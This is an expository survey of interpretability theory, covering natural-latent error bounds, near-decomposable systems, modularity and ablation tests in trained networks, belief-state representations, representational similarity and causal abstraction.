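Two deterministic latents are always available. A constant has no redundancy error but leaves all the mutual information unexplained. A copy of one observation explains all of it, but the other observation leaves some uncertainty about the copy. For two fair bits, the worst ratio found between the best deterministic and best stochastic total errors is 1.82, when the bits agree 89% of the time. The constant and the copy then each have a total error of half a bit. The best stochastic latent has some of both errors,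 but they total only about 0.275 bits. It is a coin toss when the bits disagree, and it matches them about 95% of the time when they agree.

For fair bits, they came close to a proof. They showed that no small change improves this stochastic latent, but they did not rule out a better latent. A long search over observations with three values each gave ratios of up to about 1.79, though the optimiser often got stuck in poor solutions.

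One proposed proof of the conjecture would have shown that when a constant latent and copies of either observation all have large errors, every stochastic latent does too. A commenter gave a counterexample in which each of two observations is a string of 2,000 random bits, with the first 1,000 the same in both and the rest independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but the constant and both copies have errors of 1,000 bits. A general proof therefore needs a way to find latents that keep only part of an observation.

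### The proof of August 2026

Lorell posted a proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of directing language models to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem covers any two observations with finitely many possible values, however many. It says that there is a deterministic function of the observations, Γ, such that for every latent Λ,

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C · [ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ]

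with C = 1771. The constant does not depend on the distribution or on the number of values, so this is proportional degradation. The theorem needs no assumption of positive probabilities. Another researcher had written the conjecture in Lean independently, and the proof also establishes that version.

The theorem avoids the problem with resampling because it guarantees only that a good Γ exists, without giving a way to get it from Λ. The Lean proof is little help in finding Γ. Lorell described the proof as unfit for presentation in prose and wants a simpler, constructive one.

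A constant of 1771 is too large for most uses. Guaranteeing a deterministic latent with a total error of 0.1 bits would require a stochastic latent with a total error below 0.00006 bits. Contributors soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, which loosens the requirement to about 0.001 bits. The best possible constant is at least 1.948, so the 1.82 from the numerical search was not the worst case. If the best constant is about 2, as Lorell expects, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.05 bits would be enough. Another Lean proof covers any number of observations, with a constant that depends on their number.

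The theorem compares sums of errors, so Γ may explain less than Λ if smaller redundancy errors offset the difference. One commenter wanted a stronger result in which Γ must explain at least as much as Λ, and only its redundancy errors may grow by a fixed multiple. Another posted a counterexample from the AI model Claude Opus 5, and the first commenter agreed that it disproves the stronger result.

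A fair bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time share 0.531 bits of information. A latent that reveals the first bit one time in a hundred, and is blank otherwise, leaves 0.526 bits unexplained and has a total redundancy error of 0.0047 bits. A constant leaves all 0.531 bits unexplained, slightly more than the latent does. Any non-constant function of the two bits has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, 100 times that of the latent. If the latent reveals the bit one time in a million, the factor is a million.

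The failure disappears if Γ may leave more unexplained than Λ does by any fixed positive amount, however small, because a constant Γ then qualifies when Λ reveals the bit rarely enough. A stochastic latent can use independent randomness to copy the bit with any chosen probability and otherwise take a constant value, but a function of the observations must either always copy the bit or always be constant.

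## Modules in trained networks

A large neural network has too many weights to study all at once, so researchers would like to divide it into modules, understand each one separately, and then combine the explanations. This would be safe if the modules had no effect on each other, but in real networks they nearly always have some. The classical theory of such approximate modules comes from economics.

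### Nearly decomposable systems

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied systems whose variables fall into blocks, with strong effects within blocks and weak ones between them. They treated such a system as a set of independent blocks combined with a much smaller system that has one variable per block.

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a perfectly insulated building. The walls between rooms are good insulators, but thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. In Simon's figures, heat passes between neighbouring cubicles 50 to 100 times as easily within a room as through a wall. After several hours the cubicles in each room have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others.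 In the long run it depends on them only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the long-run changes.

The wasp from the discussion of natural latents shows how long "the short run" lasts. Suppose it changes rooms with probability 0.001 per minute. Within a room, it moves between the window and the lamp with probability 0.3 per minute. After five minutes, where in the room it started makes only about one percentage point of difference to where it is now. The probability that it is in its original room after t minutes is

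½ · (1 + 0.998ᵗ)

| Minutes | Probability of being in the original room |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.9% |
| 500 | 68.4% |
| 2,000 | 50.9% |

A model that ignores the door always gives the wasp a 100% chance of being in its original room. That is very accurate for the first ten minutes, but from minute 347 on, a model that gives each room 50% is closer to the truth. The time scale is 1/(2 × 0.001), or 500 minutes, after which the original room's lead in probability over the other room has fallen to 37% of its initial value.

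*Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) related the accuracy of the approximation to both the strongest coupling between blocks and the strength of the connections within each block. If the wasp moved between window and lamp only once in a thousand minutes, the rooms would start to mix before either had settled down, and one variable per room would not be enough.

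A claim that a system is modular therefore needs a time horizon. In a neural network, the steps might be layers, or generated words if each word depends on the earlier ones. A leak of one part in a thousand per step would hardly matter over four layers, but it could dominate over several thousand words.

Simon argues that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, though he concedes that they are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems. Whether they are also common among trained networks is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what one measures.

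### Connections, dependence and function

People call two groups of neurons separate modules on at least three grounds:

- **Connections:** few or weak weights run between the groups.
- **Dependence:** the groups' activations have little leftover dependence given the interface, the signals through which the groups are supposed to communicate.
- **Function:** disturbing one group hardly changes what the other does.

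*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) uses two sets of images, each image showing two handwritten digits side by side. In one set the two digits are always the same, and the network has to name that digit. In the other set the digits are independent, and the network has to give the last digit of their sum.

A network could have one group of neurons that identifies the left digit and another that identifies the right, with no connections between them. If all digits are equally common, the two groups share 3.32 bits of information on the first set and none on the second. The wiring is the same in both cases, so the dependence on the first set comes entirely from a shared cause in the data, just as bad food made both of Reichenbach's actors ill.

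The measured dependence also varies with the choice of interface. On the second set, the groups are independent until we condition on the correct answer, and then they share 3.32 bits, because anyone who knows the last digit of the sum can work out either digit from the other. If we condition on the entire image, the leftover dependence is zero for every way of dividing the network, since the image determines all the activations. A test of dependence is therefore informative only if the interface leaves out most of the input.

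### Counting connections

Filan and colleagues measured modularity from the weights alone. They treated each network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights as edge weights, and used an algorithm to divide the neurons into k clusters. Some share of each cluster's total connection weight leads outside the cluster. The n-cut is the sum of these shares, and dividing it by k gives the average share.

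In their main experiments, Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to recognise digits or items of clothing, then pruned 90% of the weights. To test whether any clustering was just a by-product of having a few large weights, they shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the network again.

When the pruned digit networks were divided into ten clusters, an average of 71% of connection weight crossed cluster boundaries, compared with 74% after shuffling. Training with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, reduced the share to 67%. All ten networks trained each way were more clusterable than all 320 shuffled versions. So the effect is real, but these networks are far from decomposable in Simon's sense. By the same measure, only about 3% of the heat conduction in his building crosses between rooms.

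*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Of ten networks trained on small colour photographs, only one was more modular than all its shuffled versions, and five were less modular than all of theirs.

Training can increase clusterability. When Filan and colleagues trained a small digit-classification network with a penalty on connections between clusters, the share of weight crossing cluster boundaries fell from 84% to 74% with no loss of accuracy. In pruned versions, the share fell from 59% to 46%, but test accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 89.6%.

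However, weights are an imperfect guide to influence. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 changes the graph a lot but leaves the network's function unchanged. Filan and colleagues normalised the weights to guard against this when they trained for clusterability. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) clusters neurons by similarity rather than by weights, and it too warns that modularity in graph theory differs from what engineers mean by functional modules.

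### Resampling tests

Researchers test function directly by ablation, which means disabling part of a network and seeing what changes. The simplest versions set the part's activations to zero or to their average, but either value might never occur in normal use, so the network may fail just because the value is unusual.

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues prefer to replace a part's activations with those it produced on another, randomly chosen input. This preserves the part's usual range of behaviour but removes its connection with the current input. To test the hypothesis that the part matters only through some feature Z, they choose the other input from those with the same value of Z as the current one.

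Resampling replaces the activation with a draw from P(activation | z) that is independent of everything else about the current input. The network therefore runs on the nearest distribution in which Z exactly screens off the activation from the rest. Since computing an output can't increase KL divergence, the joint distribution of outputs and correct answers changes by at most the dependence that remains between the activation and the rest given Z. It may change by much less, because later layers may ignore the information the activation carries beyond Z. A small change in function therefore doesn't imply that the remaining dependence is small.

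Chan and colleagues score a hypothesis by the percentage of loss recovered:

(baseline loss − loss with resampling) / (baseline loss − original loss)

They applied this to induction heads in a small two-layer language model. An attention head copies information between positions in a text, and an induction head is one that helps continue repeated sequences. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Durs", the head finds the earlier "Durs" and copies what followed it. Replacing the output of these heads with their output on other texts raised the loss by 0.053, from 0.160 to 0.213, and the hypotheses had to account for this increase.

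An attention head uses a query (what to look for), keys (what each position offers) and values (what to copy). The textbook account includes a simple claim about where each comes from. Chan and colleagues tested these claims separately and together, then made the account more permissive in several rounds. The last two columns compare the percentages left unexplained.

| Account | Query | Keys | Values | All together | Sum of separate shortfalls | Joint shortfall |
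|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 80 | 65 |
| Adds average attention in the first layer | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 41 | 38 |
| Adds the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 25 | 24 |
| Final | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 12 | 11 |

When the errors in the three claims were small, their joint error was roughly the sum of the separate errors, which looks like proportional degradation with a multiple of 1. But this result comes from one small model. The sum is not a strict limit even in this model, because in another version of the account the joint shortfall was 9 points and the separate shortfalls totaled 8.

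### What 90% recovered leaves open

Suppose a hypothesis recovers about 90% of the loss, as the final account of the induction heads did. The missing 11% averages 0.006 nats per prediction. As with the rare flag, however, all of it could come from errors of nearly 6 nats on one prediction in a thousand.

Errors can also cancel, because the score compares average losses. A hypothesis that makes the model worse on half of all inputs and equally better on the rest recovers 100%. Chan and colleagues found a related problem in a small model that checks whether brackets are balanced. They hypothesised that one activation mattered only through a single yes-or-no feature, and recovered 77%. They then split the activation into four terms and resampled each from a different input. This is a stronger claim, so the score should have fallen, but it rose to 84% because some inputs carried a misleading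 signal that the feature did not capture, and mixing terms from several inputs diluted it. Chan and colleagues rejected the higher score, and their remedy is to let an adversary require that the terms come from the same input, which any hypothesis that permits separate sampling also permits.

A third possibility is that other parts of the network compensate for the one that researchers disable. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer in a language model is ablated, another layer compensates. This happened even in models trained without dropout (switching off neurons during training), so dropout alone doesn't explain it.

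One can measure compensation by comparing a head's direct contribution to a token's score with the drop in that score when the head is ablated. If a head contributes 2 points and the score falls by only 0.5, other parts of the network have supplied 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) made this comparison for the attention heads of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, using a million tokens of text. For many heads in the later layers, other parts of the network partly compensated. The experiments used resampled activations, so resampling alone does not prevent compensation.

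Compensation in a network is analogous to the failure of intersection. As with the two accurate weather sensors, a network may still work when either of two heads is removed but fail when both are. Testing parts one at a time can therefore make every part of a necessary mechanism look unnecessary. Ablating the parts together reveals that the network needs them, but even twenty parts have more than a million combinations.

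A high score also does not show that every part of the explanation is necessary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined published circuits, which are subnetworks that supposedly carry out particular tasks. Removing 20% of the connections from two of these circuits made little difference to how well they approximated the full model.

### Decomposing the weights

The candidate modules so far were neurons, heads or layers, but a network's working parts need not match those divisions. Recent methods look for parts in the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. The first such method required heavy computing resources because every component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced these requirements,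 and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each the product of a column and a row. A second neural network estimates which pieces matter at each position in a text. Training favours decompositions in which few pieces matter at a time and the rest can be removed, wholly or partly, in any combination. The resulting decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads, so a search for modules made of whole heads would have missed them.

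The "any combination" requirement is essential because without it, one could invent a separate piece for every input, choose it to reproduce the network's output there, and declare all the others irrelevant. This would score 100% without explaining anything about the network. The requirement also guards against cancellation, since two pieces with opposite effects may be removable together but not separately.

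How good the decomposition looks depends on the scale. Bushnaq and colleagues report the loss in nats per token, and also the fraction of the original training after which the network was equally good:

| Pieces kept | Loss | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces and random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
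| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

In the last row, the loss is only 11% higher than the original, but the network is no better than it was after 8% of its training. This makes "recovered" percentages from different papers hard to compare.

These figures are for typical removals. Bushnaq and colleagues also used an optimiser to search for the most harmful way of removing pieces that the method had labelled unimportant. The KL divergence from the original network's predictions was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Removing certain combinations of these pieces can therefore change the predictions greatly. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, but argue that perfect robustness would be the wrong goal because of the way networks store features.

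### Interference between features

The network that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed passes 768 numbers from layer to layer at each position. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. When it does, each active feature slightly disturbs the reading of the others.

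Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.036. Suppose 25 features are active with strength 1, and each adds 0.036 or −0.036 to the reading of some inactive feature. With random signs, these errors mostly cancel and typically total about 0.18. If all the signs agree, the total is 0.90, almost as strong as an active feature. So the errors add up when features that tend to occur together also overlap with the inactive feature in the same direction.

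Noise builds up over many layers unless the network removes it. If every layer adds an independent disturbance of 0.18 and none of it is removed, the noise reaches the strength of a real feature after about 31 layers. If the disturbances all point in the same direction, it reaches that strength after six.

A threshold can keep interference from building up across layers. Suppose neurons output zero for any reading below 0.5 and subtract 0.5 from the rest. With random signs, about one inactive feature in 500 exceeds the threshold. In a network with 10,000 features, that is about 20 false activations per layer, but most are so weak that together they add less than 2% to the variance of the interference in the next layer. As with Boyen and Koller's approximate beliefs, errors stay bounded if each step removes them faster than new ones appear.

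Resampling tests barely detect this noise. Replacing the interference with interference from another input doesn't change its average size, so the loss stays about the same unless the network was correcting for it. But an adversary can turn harmless noise into a large error. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each contribute 0.001 or −0.001 to some reading. Their total is typically about 0.1 in size, but switching off only the negative ones raises it to about 5.

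Part of the 40.2 nats may therefore come from this kind of selection and not from mistakes in the decomposition. To limit this selection, Bushnaq and colleagues made the optimiser use the same removals for every text in a batch, so that it could not tune them to the noise in a single text. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest judging it by the changes people would want to make. For instance, someone who removes the pieces that matter for biology needs the network to behave as before on other subjects.

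Bushnaq and colleagues edited a single piece involved in emoticons so that the network would complete them with the letter "o". The edit worked, with some side effects. For comparison, they used a standard method to train small corrections to the same weight matrix. On nearby text, a correction trained on ten examples had a better balance of success and side effects than the manual edit, but not on text in general. With 947 examples, the trained correction was better on both kinds of text. They had picked emoticons because the network seemed to have a few pieces devoted solely to them, so most other edits would probably be harder to contain.

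## Claims that trained networks share abstractions

Modularity concerns the internal structure of a single network. Other claims relate a network to something outside it, such as the process that generated its data, a second network, an algorithm, or the concepts people use. Most of these claims are based on exact theorems whose conditions trained networks meet only approximately.

### Networks that track a belief state

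A belief state screens off the past from the future, so a network trained to predict the next token might learn one. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for belief states in small transformers.

Their main data source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two at random. It then emits its own token with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075. After the tokens "A, A", an observer who started with no information should be 97% sure of the first state. After "A, B", the probabilities of the three states should be 36%, 59% and 5%. If we plot every possible belief as a point in a triangle, the points form a fractal.

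The network passed 64 numbers from layer to layer at each position. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the correct belief b from these activations a:

b ≈ Wa + c

The map has 195 coefficients, far fewer than the nearly 90,000 possible sequences of up to ten tokens. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so the decoded beliefs were typically about 0.02 from the correct ones, and plotting them reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the rest. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle.

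In Mess3, the belief and the next-token prediction determine each other, so the network might have stored only the prediction. A second process, which emits two random bits and then a bit showing whether they differ, distinguishes beliefs from predictions because many of its 36 belief states have the same next-token prediction. The network's layers together represented all these beliefs, though no single layer did. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

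Trained networks are never quite optimal. For a recurrent network, which updates a memory M after each token, the chain rule shows how much this matters. If the network's average loss exceeds the optimum by at most δ at each of the next k tokens, then

I(past; next k tokens | M) ≤ kδ

because any information about a later token that is missing from M will also be missing when the network has to predict that token. This is proportional degradation, with a multiple that grows with the horizon. The bound does not apply to a transformer's activations at one position, since a transformer can also look back at earlier positions.

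The bound also concerns only how much information the memory contains, not how the network arranges it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, built by hand, that solves the second task without representing the beliefs linearly. Training tends to produce linear representation, but no theorem about optimal prediction implies it. In the experiments, the fit improved as the loss approached the optimum, but the processes had at most five hidden states. For language or a realistic board game, a full belief state would have more dimensions than the network, so the network could store it only in compressed form.

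### Factors that are only nearly independent

One way to compress a belief is to store a separate belief about each part of the world. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks do this. They ran five processes side by side: three versions of Mess3 and two versions of another process whose beliefs are also two-dimensional. They encoded each combination of outputs as one of 432 tokens, and nothing about a token showed that it combined several outputs.

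A belief about the joint state of five parts with three states each can vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. If the parts are independent given the tokens, five separate beliefs are enough, and together these need only ten dimensions. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the networks' activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The dimensions for different parts were nearly perpendicular. Networks with room for the joint representation still used the smaller one. The result also held when each part's behaviour depended on the outputs of the parts before it, because the tokens still screened off the parts from each other.

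The researchers then broke the independence by giving each token a probability ε of being replaced by a random one. Only a genuine token is evidence about the parts, and it is evidence about all of them. If later tokens suggest that one part of an earlier token was genuine, the other parts probably were too, so the correct beliefs about the parts become dependent.

This dependence can be small. With ε = 0.2, two of the Mess3 parts share about 0.0015 bits of information after the first token. Using a separate belief for each part at one step raises the expected loss on the next token by at most the total dependence among the parts. If this is repeated at every step, the accumulated error stays bounded as long as the process mixes, as with Boyen and Koller's factored beliefs.

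At every noise level up to 0.5, the networks settled on about ten dimensions within the first hundreds of training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise and slowly added dimensions when there was more. Shai and colleagues infer that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring. Another explanation is that representing the beliefs separately provides most of the possible reduction in loss, and training tends to find the largest reductions first. The measurement also leaves out 5% of the variance, where a network could store a weak dependence between parts.

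Decoding a belief from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. To address this for processes that influence each other, *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) replaced the network's belief about one process with a different belief, and found that each belief could be steered individually.

### Similar predictions and different representations

Two networks that make the same predictions might still represent their inputs differently. For a large class of networks, including many language models, exact equality of predictions rules out most differences. These networks turn an input x into a vector f(x), its embedding, and have a vector g(y) for each possible output y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), so for any reference output y₀,

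log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

Suppose a second network, with embedding f′, gives every output exactly the same probability as the first network does. The left side is then the same for both networks. If the embeddings have M dimensions, M outputs whose difference vectors are linearly independent give M equations, which is enough to solve for f(x). This gives f(x) = A f′(x), with the same matrix A for every input, so the two embeddings are the same up to a linear transformation.

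*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that this conclusion fails if the predictions are only close in KL divergence. The equations use log-probabilities for all outputs, including very improbable ones, but KL divergence gives the improbable ones almost no weight. Suppose two networks both give a picture a 99.99% chance of showing a truck. The first gives nearly all the rest to "automobile" and 10⁻⁸ to "horse", and the second does the reverse. The KL divergence is only 0.0009 nats, but the log-ratio of "automobile" to "horse" is 9.2 in the first network and −9.2 in the second.

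Their construction makes such a disagreement systematic. In the first network, all the output vectors have length ρ but point in different directions, and each embedding lies closest to the vector for its most likely output. The second network assigns the same vectors to different outputs, and each embedding moves to keep the same angle to the vector for its most likely output. As ρ grows, both networks assign a probability near 1 to the same output for each input, while their embeddings stay fixed and differ by more than a linear transformation.

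| Length of output vectors | KL divergence | Similarity of embeddings (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Similarity here is the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if the embeddings are linear transformations of each other. Two classifiers can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss and still have very different embeddings.

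Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in two networks that they trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional embeddings. The truck cluster lay between the automobile and ship clusters in one network, and between the automobile and horse clusters in the other. This shows that networks with nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) can differ internally. It doesn't show that networks with nearly equal predictions can, because the KL divergence between these networks' predictions was about 1.1.

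To recover a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues replaced KL divergence with a distance based on log-probabilities. For each output y, let ψ(y) be the standard deviation of log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) over inputs. The main part of the distance is

max over y of SD over x of [ log p(y|x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y|x)/ψ′(y) ]

where the primes refer to the second network. Other terms make the same kind of comparison across outputs. If the distance is at most ε, then the embeddings, after suitable linear transformations, differ by at most 2Mε on a scale from 0 to 1. This is proportional degradation again, but the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). That means 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.00065 for 768, while the two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. The distance also depends on almost every output, however improbable, so two language models could be far apart because of tokens that neither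 would ever produce.

Training may make networks more alike than these theorems guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks of different widths on a simple task with two-dimensional inputs, using twenty random starting points for each width. Wider networks were closer to each other under the new distance and had more similar embeddings.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it, the hypothesis is that as networks improve, their representations approach one that reflects the statistical structure of the world, whatever their architecture and whether they learn from text or images. Huh and colleagues tested this by comparing which items different networks place close together. One of their measures uses 1,024 pictures with captions. It finds the k nearest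 neighbours of each picture in an image network and of its caption in a language network, then calculates how much the two sets overlap.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that this overlap captures only coarse structure. As they added data, the overlap collapsed unless k grew in proportion. This would happen if two networks sorted items into the same 100 equally common categories but arranged the items within each category in unrelated ways. With 1,000 items, each item has nine others in its category, so the nine nearest neighbours match perfectly. With a million items, each has 9,999 others, and the nine nearest neighbours overlap by about 0.1%.

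Neither stronger language models nor more detailed captions produced fine-grained agreement. This is unsurprising if we treat a picture and its caption as two observations, since a latent that can be determined from either one alone cannot contain details that the caption omits. The networks do agree coarsely, but that is much weaker than sharing a single representation.

Scores can also rise for reasons other than convergence. For example, a larger network has more layers, so a search for the best-matching pair of layers is more likely to find a good match by chance. Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), corrected for such effects by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that their correction largely removed the upward trends in measures of overall geometry,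 but the trends in neighbour overlap remained. Larger networks increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, though not on how far apart they are.

These findings suggest that networks share some structure, and that how much they share depends on the scale examined, but not that the linear equivalence in the exact theorem holds approximately across different kinds of networks.

### Networks as implementations of algorithms

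Another way to find an abstraction in a network is to show that the network carries out a particular algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction defines this by comparing two models of the same system, one detailed and one simple. A map τ turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one. One can intervene on the detailed model, run it, and apply τ to the result, or one can translate the intervention, apply it to the simple model, and run that. The simple model is an exact abstraction if both methods give the same result for every allowed intervention in every circumstance.

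*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) allows the predicted effects of an intervention to differ by up to α between a detailed model and a simple one. In its El Niño example, the detailed model has wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points in the Pacific, and the simple model has one variable for wind speed and one for sea temperature. The paper defines several versions of the error because the worst case can be misleading. For example, superheating one corner of a room and freezing the rest could bring the average temperature to 70°F, but no ordinary heater does this. One version therefore averages over the ways people are likely to carry out an intervention.

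The bound on the total error depends on whether the abstraction or the approximation comes first. If an exact abstraction τ comes first and the approximation has error α, the total error is at most α. If the approximation comes first, the bound is kα, where k measures how much τ magnifies the approximation's errors. No single k works for every τ. Suppose the detailed state is a string of n bits, and the abstract state is whether the number of ones is odd. An approximation that always gets exactly one bit wrong has an error of 1/n, measured as the share of wrong bits. This error approaches zero as n grows, but the abstract state is always wrong.

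*Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Geiger and colleagues, develops the theory as a common language for interpretability research. Researchers test whether a network implements an algorithm by using interchange interventions, which replace part of the network's activations on one input with those from another. Suppose a network receives four items and reports whether the statements "the first two match" and "the last two match" have the same truth value. If both pairs match, the answer is yes. If we then replace the activations that supposedly represent the first statement with those from an input whose first two items differ, the algorithm's answer becomes no, and the network's answer should too. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of such tests in which the two answers agree.

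The relevant activations need not be individual neurons, so researchers first apply an invertible map to a layer and then replace some of the resulting coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map may be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm counts as an abstraction of almost any network that solves the task. Their theorem assumes that:

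- the possible inputs are countable;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network gives the correct answers.

If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input and return the values of the algorithm's variables. It can then convert any combination of these values into an activation that produces the required output. The same preservation of information made compression impossible to measure in networks without noise. The exact condition is so easy to meet here that meeting it is little evidence about how the network works.

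The experiments went further than the theorem, because the maps also worked on networks that could not do the task. For the four-item problem, nonlinear maps reached more than 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on completing sentences. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The 410-million-parameter model began to learn this task at around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, interchange accuracy was nearly perfect throughout training and even before it began.

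Scores from linear maps followed the model's real ability much more closely, which seems to favour linear maps. But even these scores were sometimes higher than the model's own, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Their best practical test was whether a map generalised. The nonlinear map scored well on new sentences containing familiar names, but poorly when the training and test sentences used different names.

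This objection is weaker against the belief-state experiments. They used a linear map with few coefficients, tested it on sequences left out of the fit, and did not find the fractal after shuffling.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The broadest of these claims is Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical essay, states it as the view that a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge on certain summaries of the world, which are small compared with the world but keep the information relevant for prediction. If this is true, people and AI systems could share concepts they learned separately.

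Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner examined the early theory in *Natural Abstractions*. They separated the claim that many systems use similar abstractions from the mathematical claim that such abstractions consist of redundant information, and wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results. They objected that important claims lacked theoretical support, partly because the theorems applied only to exact or limiting cases.

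The telephone theorem shows why a limit can be a problem. It concerns a message passed along a long chain in which each stage depends only on the one before. Information about the start can never increase along the chain, so it approaches a limit. The theorem states that, in the limit, quantities that each stage passes on unchanged carry all the surviving information.

The wasp that changes rooms with probability 0.001 per minute forms such a chain. In the limit, no information about its starting room survives, so by the theorem there is no lasting abstraction. But the wasp's current room still carries 0.92 bits about its starting room after ten minutes and 0.56 bits after 100. An agent that acts within those 100 minutes therefore has good reason to use the concept of a room, even though this doesn't follow from the theorem about the limit.

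A second early result generalised the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. According to *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, the aim was to show that natural abstractions take the form of exponential families. The theorem requires exactly sufficient summaries, but nearly sufficient ones also exist outside exponential families, as the median of Cauchy readings showed.

Wentworth largely accepted that theoretical support was missing. He had assumed, based on intuition from physics, that information preserved over a long distance would be low-dimensional, but he conceded that this is arguably false in general. For example, a chain that perfectly copies a million-bit string preserves all million bits. He also defended working with sketches while the right formal definitions are unknown.

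Chan, Lang and Jenner also doubted that theory was a good way to find out whether different minds converge. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, credited Wentworth with good intuitions but found the technical ideas oversold and underwhelming on close inspection.

The later work on natural latents partly answers this criticism, because its central theorem has an explicit error bound and does not need a limit. Applying the theorem to two trained networks would still require measuring how well their latents mediate between observations and how redundant those latents are. The networks would also have to make the same predictions. The example of tiny mixtures shows that a small KL divergence relative to the size of the system is not enough.
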